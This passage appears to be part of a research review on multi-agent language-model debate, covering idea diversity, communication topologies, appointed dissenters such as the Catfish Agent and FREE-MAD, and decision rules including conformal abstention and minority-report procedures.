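Final proposals were less varied with blind writing than when agents read the whole conversation from the start, although the paper's main text recommends blind writing because it made contributions more varied early in the discussion. With blind writing, the score for variety within topics fell from 3.13 to 2.67 for senior researchers, with a drop on all 20 topics, and barely changed for doctoral students. With GPT-5.1, blind writing scored 2.53, compared with 1.66 for the standard discussion and 2.82 when agents always saw everything.

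A likely explanation is that agents running the same model often start with the same idea even when they work separately and can't copy each other, while an agent that has read that idea has a reason to suggest another.

Mixing different models may help, although their ideas overlap too. Chen and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, for the finding that language models converge on similar content however they are prompted. They still saw gains from teams that mixed DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In the horizontal arrangement, mixing raised the within-topic score from 2.8 to 3.4 and increased it on 19 of 20 topics. A smaller test on five topics found no gain for horizontal teams and a 34% gain for interdisciplinary ones. That test used half as many proposals per topic as the single-model runs, which tends to lower the Vendi score, so it may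 understate the benefit of mixing. The study didn't report results for teams made up only of GPT-4o or only of Claude, so the gains may come from one of those models having more varied ideas than DeepSeek rather than from mixing.

Discussion can also improve each idea while making repeated runs more alike. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared debates among five copies of a model with picking the best of five separate answers. On scientific ideas, debate raised Qwen3-8B's quality score from 67.2 to 74.0 but lowered the Vendi score, a measure of variety, from 2.58 to 2.47 over 15 runs. They then gave each agent a lasting style of thinking, such as analytical or emotional, and let it read only the two answers least like its own. The Vendi score rose to 3.04, while quality fell to 71.5. With Gemma 3 12B, the same method raised the Vendi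 score from 2.44 to 3.51 with almost no loss of quality. This doesn't contradict the finding that personas make small models worse at questions with one right answer, because these agents were given styles of thinking for open-ended tasks.

### Should every agent read every answer?

In a fully connected debate, D sees three agents with the wrong total and one ally, E. If D instead reads two colleagues chosen at random, half the time it sees two wrong answers, and the other half it sees one wrong answer and E's right one. A sparse network can therefore hide an ally as well as opponents, which is a drawback because unanimous peers are more persuasive than divided ones. But the agents also don't all react to the same answers, so one bad round is less likely to mislead everyone at once.

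*Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024) found that sparsely connected debates matched or beat fully connected ones while using much less computation. In teams of different models, giving the stronger models more connections worked better.

The method used to choose which agents read each other seems to matter little. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, ran teams of eight GPT-4o-mini agents that each read two others for 13 exchanges. Average accuracy on five tests was 76.3% with fixed neighbours, 76.9% with new random neighbours at each exchange, 76.5% when the connections depended on how much the agents disagreed, and 76.3% when software had learned which connections to keep. Stopping after two exchanges gave 77.3% and used 78% fewer tokens.

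Short debates did at least as well on average as full-length ones with three of the four models tested. With GPT-5.6 Luna, average accuracy on three tests was 82.0% after two exchanges and 79.3% after all 13, whereas with GPT-4.1 it rose from 82.2% to 84.0%. The main comparisons didn't include a fully connected team, so they help a designer choose among sparse networks but don't show that sparse networks are better than fully connected ones.

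Sparse networks spread information slowly, which is a disadvantage when agents hold different facts. If eight agents sit in a ring and each reads its two neighbours, a private fact needs four exchanges to reach the agent on the far side, even if every agent passes it on. After two exchanges, only five of the eight have it. A rule that works well when every agent has the same evidence could therefore fail on a hidden profile.

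### Hiding names and choosing whom to read

Another option is to show agents all the answers but hide who gave them. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed the labels that let an agent tell its own earlier answer from its peers'. They found that agents gave too much weight to their peers' answers far more often than to their own. Without labels, an agent has to treat all the answers alike, which should reduce both errors.

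Anonymity also hides useful information. Whether D should give way depends on how reliable its peer is, and D can't judge that without knowing who the peer is. Anonymity also leaves the majority visible, since three anonymous agents answering 560 still outnumber one answering 595.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, go further and adjust the connections between agents during the debate. After each round, their software measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. A small program trained by reinforcement learning then chooses which answers each agent reads next, and a second adjusts how random each agent's output is. Training rewards both programs when the team's final answer is right, and leaves the language models unchanged.

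This August 2026 study reports the following averages for Qwen3-8B, each over four tests:

| Method | Mathematics | Tokens per problem | Other questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65.2% | 4,500 | 68.2% | 3,000 |
| Vote over 16 answers | 66.6% | 23,700 | 66.9% | 11,900 |
| Ordinary debate | 65.3% | 33,500 | 65.5% | 24,300 |
| Regulated debate | 72.3% | 10,900 | 73.7% | 7,600 |

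On both sets of tests, this method beat a vote that used more computation, which few debate methods do. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it also beat ordinary debate, by 62.6% to 49.3% on mathematics, though that comparison didn't include a vote. Removing the program that chooses peers lowered accuracy the most, so the gain doesn't come only from adjusting the randomness.

Two features of the design may make the method look better than it is. It was trained on questions with known answers, which most of its competitors were not, although it also did well on tests it hadn't trained on. All the agents also had personas, which may have made the ordinary vote less accurate. Because the software never checks whether an answer is right, it presumably learns which patterns of agreement tend to accompany mistakes, and those patterns could change with a different model or task.

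### Can several small debates beat one large crowd?

A team can also split into groups that discuss a question among themselves but not with other groups. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tried this with 5,180 people at a live event. Participants estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then by agreeing on answers in groups of five. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first estimates. On questions that people answered twice without discussion, answering again reduced error by less than 3%.

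In the human experiment, discussion made the members of each group more alike but made the groups differ more from one another. The groups' answers were also less biased than the averages of their members' first estimates. For example, groups that answer 500, 560, 620 and 700 gems have each reached agreement, yet their average is exactly 595. The increased difference between groups is also a problem for an argument by Nguyen and colleagues, who claim to prove that a loss of variety within each session must make separate sessions more alike.

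*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) tested the method with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. One agent of each kind joined a group chat and tried to agree on the number of disks in a photographed jar. The group's answer had a squared error of 0.164 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.195 for the average of the same agents' first estimates, so it was typically off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 2.8. Discussion also did better than just showing the agents one another's numbers. It helped with judging research papers, detecting sabotage by another agent and forecasting World Cup matches, but groups of copies of one model didn't benefit.

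This seems to conflict with the finding in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* that voting slightly beats debate in mixed teams. But the tasks differ, since an average can benefit from a number that nobody first proposed, while a vote has to pick one of the answers given. The amount of computation differs too, because a group could exchange up to 30 messages. A fair comparison would give each agent a similar amount of time to think alone. Judging by its title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also reports a less favourable result for weaker models.

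Averages over many such groups did beat averages over the same number of individual agents. But the agent groups all used the same three models, whereas each human group had five new people. If all three models tend to underestimate the number of disks in a jar, the average of a hundred separate debates could still be too low.

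## Does it help to appoint a dissenter or to ask for disagreement?

If no agent on the gem team is likely to challenge the majority, a developer can instruct one to do so. That agent might find the error that led to 560. But if the team had correctly answered 595, the agent would argue against that answer just as readily, and it might persuade the others to abandon it.

### What works in human groups?

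Management researchers have tested two ways of organising disagreement. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup criticises the group's favoured plan. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also argue for a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared both with ordinary consensus-seeking. Groups using either technique made better recommendations than their average member, but consensus groups did not. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't.

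A sincere dissenter seems to work better still. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Some faced a dissenter who sincerely wanted a higher award, while others faced a devil's advocate who made the same arguments at the experimenter's request. Those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their own view. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. The sincere dissenter again did better, even when participants knew that the devil's advocate really held the view.

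In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's suggested explanation is that you can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) repeats the common explanation that people argue badly for things they don't believe, but that can't explain the first experiment, because the arguments were identical.

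Real disagreement also helps groups with hidden profiles. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), groups of three chose one of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. Each member saw only part of this information, which made the other three candidates look better than the best one. The researchers asked each person which candidate they preferred, then formed the groups based on those preferences.

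| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody was right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one member was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the available facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and brought up 54%. Groups in which all three members disagreed brought up somewhat more facts than groups split two against one (74% compared with 67%), but the two kinds of group chose the best candidate about equally often.

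Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit from disagreement, but they tried to create it by varying what members read, which doesn't reliably produce different preferences. When every member initially favoured a wrong candidate, the gain from disagreement was only just statistically significant. The gain was larger when someone already favoured the right candidate, but nobody can appoint such a person without knowing the answer.

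Devil's advocacy may still help when group members really disagree. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that it improved decisions on a hidden profile task but also caused more personal conflict. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups were less likely to keep funding a losing option when members started with different preferences and one of them also played devil's advocate.

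### The Catfish Agent

The most elaborate appointed dissenter for language model teams is the Catfish Agent, which takes its name from the story that a catfish in a tank keeps the sardines lively. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, designed it for teams that answer medical questions. A moderator agent first rates each case as basic, intermediate or advanced, and the rating determines how freely the Catfish Agent can act:

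| Case | Who works on it | What the Catfish Agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The moderator alone | Reviews the moderator's first diagnosis |
| Intermediate | A group of specialists | Takes an assigned specialty and watches each turn for errors, missed diagnoses and weak reasoning |
| Advanced | Several teams, one after another | Chooses its own specialty and moves between teams |

The dissenter adjusts the strength of its objection to how the other agents are agreeing. If they are converging on thin evidence, it asks them to consider other possibilities. If they have already reached a conclusion without solid support, it asks pointed questions. It challenges their reasoning directly only when they agree quickly and uncritically. An intermediate discussion ends if two objections in a row produce no real disagreement.

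The Catfish Agent can also decide not to object, so the fact that it objects gives the team some information about whether an answer is wrong. Suppose a critic objects to 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. An objection then multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. If a critic must always object, an objection leaves the odds unchanged, and the team can learn only from the content of its objections.

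With OpenAI's o3-mini in every role, the team averaged 45% on nine sets of hard medical questions, compared with 28% for o3-mini alone. With GPT-4o, the team averaged 33%, compared with 25% for a vote over several step-by-step answers. Nearly half of the gain with GPT-4o came from one of the nine sets, and Wang and colleagues didn't give the team and the vote equal amounts of computation.

They also removed parts of the design on one set of 100 questions, using GPT-4o:

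| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No Catfish Agent | 36% |
| Advises the moderator only | 39% |
| Joins the team only | 44% |
| Does both, in a neutral tone | 45% |
| Does both, with adjusted tone | 50% |

This is better evidence that the dissenter helps, though the last step is a difference of only five questions and could be due to chance. The full version also produces more discussion than the version with no Catfish Agent, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

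Wang and colleagues attribute most of the errors in two earlier medical systems to "silent agreement", in which agents settle on an answer without discussing it, but their figures don't show that silence caused the errors. In one system, silent agreement produced 64.0% of all answers to these questions and 61.9% of the wrong ones, so it was no more common among the errors than among the answers in general. In the other, it was modestly more common among the wrong answers (68.1%) than among all answers (61.0%).

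The choice of questions also favours a dissenter. The benchmark includes these questions partly because models did badly on them, and a team that is usually wrong has few right answers for a dissenter to overturn. On easier questions, the same dissenter could lower accuracy, as Barrak's critics could. Wang and colleagues don't report how many right answers the Catfish Agent overturned.

### Free-MAD: asking everyone to resist the majority

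A developer can also tell every agent to resist the majority. In an early experiment, Liang and colleagues varied the instruction from "must agree" to disagreeing on every point. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) reports that moderately strong disagreement worked best. Milder prompts have had mixed results. In Mansuri and colleagues' study, asking agents not to withhold dissent increased the gain from discussion. When Wynn and colleagues promised agents a reward for right answers, the agents often abandoned more right answers.

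*FREE-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) combines a strong instruction with a new way of choosing the answer. The prompt warns that malicious agents may be spreading wrong answers. It tells each agent to set out its own reasoning, name the specific errors in the others' reasoning, and check whether it has made the same ones. Agents may not use majority opinion as a reason to switch, and they must keep their own answer if they can't tell for certain whether the others are right.

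Software then scores every answer given during the debate. An agent's first answer earns 20 points. In the first round of discussion, an agent that keeps its answer adds 10 points to it. An agent that switches takes 12.5 points from its old answer and gives 15 to the new one. These amounts shrink in later rounds, when agents have read more of one another's work and may be more prone to conform.

Suppose four members of the gem team start with 595 and one with 560, and two of the four then give way. The final vote is three to two for 560, but the scores favour 595:

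| Answer | First answers | Kept | Dropped | Adopted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 595 | 80 | 20 | −25 | 0 | 75 |
| 560 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 60 |

Cui and colleagues justify the scores by arguing that agents told to resist the majority will switch only when they find a better answer. Yet a switch counts for less here than in a final vote. An agent that keeps its answer gives it 30 points. One that switches leaves 7.5 points on its old answer and gives 15 to the new one, which puts the new answer only 7.5 points ahead. The scoring protects a team whose members give way for no good reason. But if the two agents had switched because they found a real mistake, the team would have kept the wrong answer.

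The experiments tested the prompt and the scores separately. The teams mixed a small, older model, Qwen1.5-7B, with a much stronger one, either Qwen2.5-72B or DeepSeek-V3.

| Decision method | Ordinary prompt | Prompt against conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote after one round | 54.1% | 55.7% |
| Scores after one round | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Majority vote after two rounds | 62.7% | 62.5% |
| Scores after two rounds | 69.2% | 70.4% |

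(The two-round averages leave out the AIME mathematics contests, which may be why they are higher.)

Most of the gain came from the scores. With a majority vote, telling agents to resist conformity added 1.7 points after one round and nothing after two. Scoring may help partly because it breaks ties, which are common in teams of four and which a majority vote settles by picking an answer at random or taking the first one. The results don't include a vote on the initial answers or the stronger model working alone, so we can't tell whether the debate was worth having.

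Cui and colleagues warn that resisting conformity can make agents stubborn on relatively simple tasks, and recommend choosing the prompt to suit the task. They report that weaker models became rigid on MATH500, a mathematics test, and failed to switch to correct reasoning. After two rounds, the prompt lowered the majority vote's accuracy there from 58.8% to 53.8%. The difference is only four of 80 questions, but the prompt tells agents to keep any answer they can't definitely refute, which predictably makes them stubborn. That rule would be especially harmful in a hidden profile, where an agent often can't verify the fact that should change its mind.

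### Is an assigned objection as good as a sincere one?

If an agent can't tell whether a dissenting message is sincere or assigned, the same message should affect it the same way in either case. Nemeth's result may therefore not carry over to agents that see only one another's text. A sincere dissenter could still be more useful, because it has reached a different answer on its own and that answer may be right.

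Qian came closest to testing the difference. In 300 exchanges between two agents running GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B or Inkling, Qian privately instructed one agent to oppose the message it was answering. All of the instructed replies expressed disagreement, whereas 52% of the replies they replaced had expressed strong agreement. The agents that read the forced objections disagreed more in return, but they changed their answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the original debates.

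The original debates are a poor substitute for sincere dissent because so many of their replies weren't objections. Qian's turn-by-turn results allow a rougher comparison. When an agent in these mixed pairs disagreed without being told to take the opposite side, its peer switched about 11% of the time. The gap between 11% and 7.7% could be due to chance, and some of those dissenters had been told to be hostile. Because these were opinion questions, the experiment also can't show which switches were improvements.

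Qian recommends giving agents different information or tools instead of ordering them to disagree. In one debate, an agent changed its position after its peer pointed out the ordinary reading of the question, which the agent hadn't considered. Agents with the same prompt and knowledge can rarely point out something their peers have missed.

An assigned dissenter may also fail to dissent. *When Roles Fail* (2026) assigned models to argue for or against political statements. When the facts contradicted their assigned side, Mistral Large tended to abandon the role, while Claude Sonnet tended to argue the other side. A devil's advocate that stops when the facts are against it would be useful, but a developer who counts on an objection in every discussion might not get one.

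A dissenter who is right can be very effective. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, had scripted peers argue for wrong answers to questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer. When one peer argued for the right answer, the model switched to the wrong one 54–73 percentage points less often. But the dissenter was always right, so the result shows the value of a correct ally more than that of dissent.

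### How often do false objections overturn right answers?

*Who Flips?* (2026) tested how often seven frontier models abandon a correct answer they have just given when shown an argument that a model was told to write for a wrong option. Depending on the subject, they abandoned 20.9–80.8% of their correct answers. An appointed dissenter would have to write the same kind of argument when the majority is correct.

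In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of Qwen3-4B critiqued one another's verdicts before revising their own. When they initially disagreed, wrong peers persuaded the correct agent in 35–40% of cases. The group's accuracy was 87.0%, slightly below the 87.8% of a single agent. The paper attributes this to the critique step making the correct agent doubt itself, but that agent was also outnumbered two to one. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) challenged teams' final answers and found that, on average, more changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

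The wording of a challenge may matter more than its content. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon 4 of 20 right answers. Criticizing its reasoning overturned none, as long as the criticism didn't mention that the model had been wrong before. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests telling a dissenter to question particular steps without announcing that the answer is wrong. Asking the gem team "How did you get the number of emeralds?" would expose the mistake that led to 560 and would be unlikely to make an agent abandon the correct answer, 595.

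### What would a fair test need?

A team with a dissenter should get no more computation than the team it is compared with, counting the dissenter's messages, the replies to them and any extra rounds. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that even when debate improved accuracy, the gains were modest for the computation it added.

A test of dissent should include questions the majority gets right, about as often as in real use, and report how many errors dissent fixes and how many it causes. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by He and colleagues in which a language model read whole debates and could overrule the majority. Only 42.7% of its reversals were right, but it lowered accuracy by just 1.37 points, so the change in accuracy alone would not have shown that most reversals were wrong.

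A control in which agents reconsider alone, like the one Hao and colleagues used, would show which changes the objection caused. To compare sincere with assigned dissent, researchers could collect objections from agents that had reached a different answer on their own, and instruct other agents to object to the same answers. New agents would then read one kind of objection or the other without knowing its origin. Repeating the test but telling agents the origin would show whether they discount a devil's advocate as people do.

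Some evidence suggests that a good dissenter could pass such a test. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time, and the rare reversals of a wrong consensus contributed most to accuracy. But these were ordinary debates, with no opponent instructed to prove the agents wrong.

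## How should a team decide when its members still disagree?

The gem team began with three agents answering 560 and two answering 595. What it does next depends on its rule for stopping and deciding:

| Rule | Result for the gem team |
|---|---|
| Vote on the first answers | 560, by three votes to two |
| Vote after discussion | 560, by five votes to none |
| Discuss until everyone agrees | 560, after two rounds |
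| Let a judge decide | 560 or 595, depending on whether the judge redoes the sum |
| Refer any disagreement to a person | A person receives both answers |

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of debate systems, found that 52.3% of them combined the agents' answers and 39.1% left the decision to a judge. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes a rule for when to stop, in which a judge scores how much the agents agree and a statistical test determines when the scores are high enough to end the debate. But the judge doesn't assess whether the answer is true, so this rule could also stop the gem team at 560.

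### Does the best rule depend on the task?

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared three consensus rules with four kinds of vote. Three agents with expert personas, all running either Llama 3 8B or Llama 3 70B, discussed each question. Under the consensus rules, they stopped once more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed. Under the voting rules, they talked for three rounds and then voted on their final answers.

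| Test | 8B, voting | 8B, consensus | 70B, voting | 70B, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 51.7% | 54.0% | 73.8% | 72.7% |
| Harder professional knowledge | 31.1% | 36.0% | 54.6% | 57.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 29.7% | 31.0% | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| Reading comprehension | 56.7% | 43.6% | 69.9% | 56.4% |
| Multi-step questions | 58.6% | 58.4% | 80.5% | 79.5% |
| Murder mysteries | 54.8% | 28.4% | 59.6% | 60.9% |

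(These averages leave out approval voting, in which agents may vote for several answers. On the general knowledge test, the 8B agents approved so many that 59% of their discussions ended without a decision.)

With the smaller model, consensus was 2.8 points better than voting on the three knowledge tests, and voting was 13.2 points better on the three reasoning tests. Kaesberg and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the rule by type of task. However, two thirds of voting's advantage on reasoning comes from the murder mysteries, where the smaller model had trouble following the prompt under the consensus rules. The larger model didn't have this trouble, and its consensus teams scored slightly higher there than its voting teams. With the larger model, the advantage of consensus on the knowledge tests also shrank to 0.7 points. Only reading comprehension clearly favoured voting with both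 models. Even on that test, consensus did better on questions that the text doesn't answer, so the result depends on how many of those the test includes.

Consensus teams also stopped sooner than voting teams, after an average of 1.42 rounds compared with 3.38. The agents spoke in turn and tended to build on the first speaker's answer. On the general knowledge test, 59.5% of the teams that needed unanimity reached it in the first round, so they had little disagreement to resolve. Accuracy on the multi-step questions rose by an average of 3.3 points when each agent first had to draft its own answer.

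*L-MAD*, a study of legal reasoning, tested a vote over three separate first answers, which Kaesberg and colleagues did not. With Qwen3-32B, this vote scored 90.0%, compared with 88.6% for consensus and 85.2% for a vote after discussion. With Qwen3-8B, the order was reversed, with scores of 83.0%, 87.2% and 89.4% respectively. There were only 264 questions, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. Still, neither study supports a fixed rule for each type of task, and a developer would do better to compare the rules on their own model and task.

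A judge may not be neutral. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, researchers gave judges a belief before a debate. The debate made judges 4.0–7.9 points more accurate when that belief was well-grounded and 1.7–12.6 points less accurate when it was mistaken.

### Acting only when one answer remains

A system can also decline to decide. In *From Debate to Decision* (April 2026), Wang and colleagues propose a method called conformal social choice, which works in four steps:

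1. Each agent gives a probability for every possible answer, and software averages these probabilities across the agents.
2. The software does the same for a set of questions with known answers and records how much probability the right answer received on each.
3. The developer chooses how often the right answer may fall below a cutoff, for example 5% of the time, and the software uses the known questions to set that cutoff.
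4. On a new question, the software keeps every answer at or above the cutoff. It acts if exactly one remains. If several remain, it sends the list to a person, and if none do, it asks for a full review.

To set the cutoff, the software scores each of the n known questions as 1 minus the probability of its right answer. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest, takes the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the permitted miss rate, and subtracts it from 1. With 99 known questions and α = 5%, it takes the 95th score, so the cutoff is the fifth-lowest probability given to a right answer.

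Suppose the gem team has finished its debate and all five agents answer 560. A, B and C still give 595 a 2% chance, while D and E give it 10%. The average for 595 is (3 × 2% + 2 × 10%)/5 = 5.2%, which leaves 94.8% for 560. If the fifth-lowest probability on the known questions was 4% and the tenth-lowest was 15%, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Answers that remain | What happens |
|---|---|---|
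| Act when all agree | 560 | The team orders 560 boxes |
| Conformal, 5% miss rate, cutoff 4% | 560 and 595 | A person decides |
| Conformal, 10% miss rate, cutoff 15% | 560 | The team orders 560 boxes |

The lower miss rate catches the mistake here, but it also sends more correct answers to a person.

The method guarantees that the list will include the right answer at least 95% of the time on average, if the new questions resemble the known ones and the developer fixes the number of rounds in advance. It doesn't guarantee that 95% of the answers the system acts on will be right. The guarantee also doesn't cover a system that stops at the first round in which only one answer remains.

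### How many wrong decisions does it catch?

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 4,158 questions in eight subjects, each with ten options. The three agents, running Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, answered separately and then debated for three rounds. They initially disagreed on 1,963 questions. By round three, they had reached a wrong consensus on 469 of these (23.9%), including 278 after one round. They also ended in wrong consensus on 117 questions on which they had agreed from the start, for a total of 586.

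With a 5% miss rate, the method flagged 480 of the 586 wrong consensuses (81.9%). It also flagged about 1,095 of the 3,434 correct ones (31.9%). Reviewers would have to check about 3.3 unanimous answers for each mistake they caught, which is worthwhile if letting a mistake through is worse than doing 3.3 reviews.

Simpler rules do almost as well. The table, calculated from the published counts, compares four rules for when to act on a unanimous answer:

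| Act without a person if the agents agree and... | Share of questions | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|
| No further condition | 97% | 14.6% |
| Only one answer passes the conformal cutoff | 59% | 4.3% |
| The average probability of the top answer is at least 95% | 63% | 4.6% |
| They already agreed before the debate | 53% | 5.3% |

The last rule would have sent all 469 newly formed wrong consensuses to a person. The rule makes the system act on fewer questions, but it doesn't need probabilities, known answers or debate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that simple probability thresholds catch about as many errors as their method. Their method adds the guarantee and the list of plausible answers, which could save the reviewer some work.

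The results also varied widely by subject. In mathematics, the method flagged only 11.4% of the 35 wrong consensuses. In law, it flagged 97.5% of the wrong ones but also 95.9% of the right ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. When Wang and colleagues let the system act as soon as only one answer remained, it decided just 6.2% of the law questions itself.

A much stricter setting isn't practical, because with a 1% miss rate the final lists averaged seven to nine of the ten options in every subject except mathematics. Debate had made the agents so confident in some of their mistakes that the right answers received almost no probability, and the cutoff had to be low enough to include them.

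### Learning when to overrule a majority

Referring every split to a person is expensive, so software could instead learn to predict when the minority is right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The three agents debated each of 1,754 questions for two rounds and ended in a two-to-one split on 686 of them. The lone agent was right in 175 of those splits, so always siding with it would have given the wrong answer in the other 511.

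Their program bases its decision on 22 features of each debate. Ten describe how the agents argued, such as whether the minority kept its answer throughout and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe the votes, such as how many agents changed their answer. The other eight come from GPT-4o, which rates the quality of each side's reasoning without knowing the right answer. A set of small decision trees turns these features into a probability that the minority is right, and the program overrules the majority if it is above a cutoff.

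The program overruled 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly and 9 wrongly. This raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points, from 74.3% to about 76%. It did best on school mathematics, where it was right all 11 times it overruled the majority, and made most of its mistakes on science and technology questions. In 136 of the 175 cases where a minority was right, it kept the majority's answer.

GPT-4o did worse than the program when it read the full debates and decided the answer. It made 70 correct reversals and 94 wrong ones, the net loss mentioned earlier. He et al. attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the agents. But the program also had a cutoff that made it cautious, which GPT-4o lacked, so the program's advantage may come partly from caution rather than better judgement.

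The gain of 1.71 points is probably somewhat optimistic, because He and colleagues chose a separate cutoff for each of the six question sets using the same predictions on which they measured the gain. With the best single cutoff for all six, the gain was 1.08 points. On the other hand, they count a reversal as wrong whenever the minority was wrong, even if the majority was wrong too and the reversal did no harm.

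Minority Sentinel can't help a team that is already unanimous, because there is no minority left to assess. It might have helped the gem team after one round of debate, but not after two.

### Checks that don't depend on agreement

Running a program shows how it behaves, regardless of what the agents think. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* tested how this check works alongside a panel of seven models from different companies that judged whether programs were correct. The main results cover the 291 of 600 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, and these programs were easier than average.

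After one exchange of views, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than a point. Before any exchange, the panel was wrong about 24 programs, and it was split on 16 of them. After three exchanges, it was wrong about 22 and unanimous on all of them.

The outside check used software to run each program on a fifth of its tests, and the result replaced one judge's vote. Before discussion, this could correct the verdict on two programs. After discussion, it corrected none, because a single vote can change only a four-to-three decision and almost no decisions were still that close. Having each judge reconsider alone, without discussion, would have produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity. The paper therefore recommends running the check before agents reconsider their answers or read one another's.

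But there is little reason to treat a test result as one vote in seven. A program that fails a valid test is wrong even if every judge approves it. Passing is weaker evidence, because the program may fail a test that nobody ran. In the paper's experiment, the test result could overrule the panel after discussion, but only one of three reversals was right. The two wrong reversals must have approved programs that the panel had rejected, since a program that fails any of its tests also fails the full set that defines correctness. A rule that lets a failed test reject a program, but never lets a pass approve one, would have avoided both mistakes.

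Similarly, a proof checker confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the previous ones, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question. The gem team could write a short program to add 175, 140 and 280, but if the agent that wrote it had misread the puzzle, the program could still return 560. The museum's inventory is a better check because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the puzzle. Many decisions, such as whether to accept a research paper, have no such check.

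### Which rules keep the minority's reasons?

A vote records how many agents disagreed but not why, and a unanimous result after discussion doesn't even show how many had disagreed earlier. Conformal social choice returns the rival answers without the arguments for them. Minority Sentinel uses the arguments but returns only a decision.

*From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) presents a procedure in which four agents with different roles propose, challenge and score options. Each session ends with a record of the chosen option, the unresolved objections, the minority's position and reasons, and the conditions for reopening the decision.

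In tests on 45 tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 98% of sessions using Prakash's procedure produced a minority report. Single agents, ordinary debates and votes produced none, but they weren't required to. The procedure used about 62 times as many tokens as a single agent, and a language model rated its answers lower on average (8.24 out of 10, compared with 8.84). It beat the single agent only on the five hidden profile tasks, by 9.56 to 9.25. Since nearly every decision came with a minority report, readers can't use the presence of one to choose which decisions to check. Prakash also didn't test whether the reports help anyone find a mistake.

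A team could use fewer resources by saving each agent's first answer and reasoning before the discussion starts. A reviewer could then see from D's original working that there are 280 emeralds.

Other systems make objections part of the stopping rule. *BoardroomAI* (2026) recommends a decision only after the team has answered each objection, accepted it as a remaining concern, or had a person defer it. Otherwise it reports the decision as unresolved. Its minority reports include the evidence behind each remaining objection and what would change the recommendation.

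*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) uses a stricter rule. The protocol accepts a proposal only if the objecting agent has withdrawn every concrete, checkable objection or acknowledged a documented rebuttal. If that hasn't happened by the last round, the proposal is rejected. This lets a lone dissenter block a proposal, but an agent that conforms easily may acknowledge a bad rebuttal. A reviewer could at least see the objection it dropped in the documented exchange.
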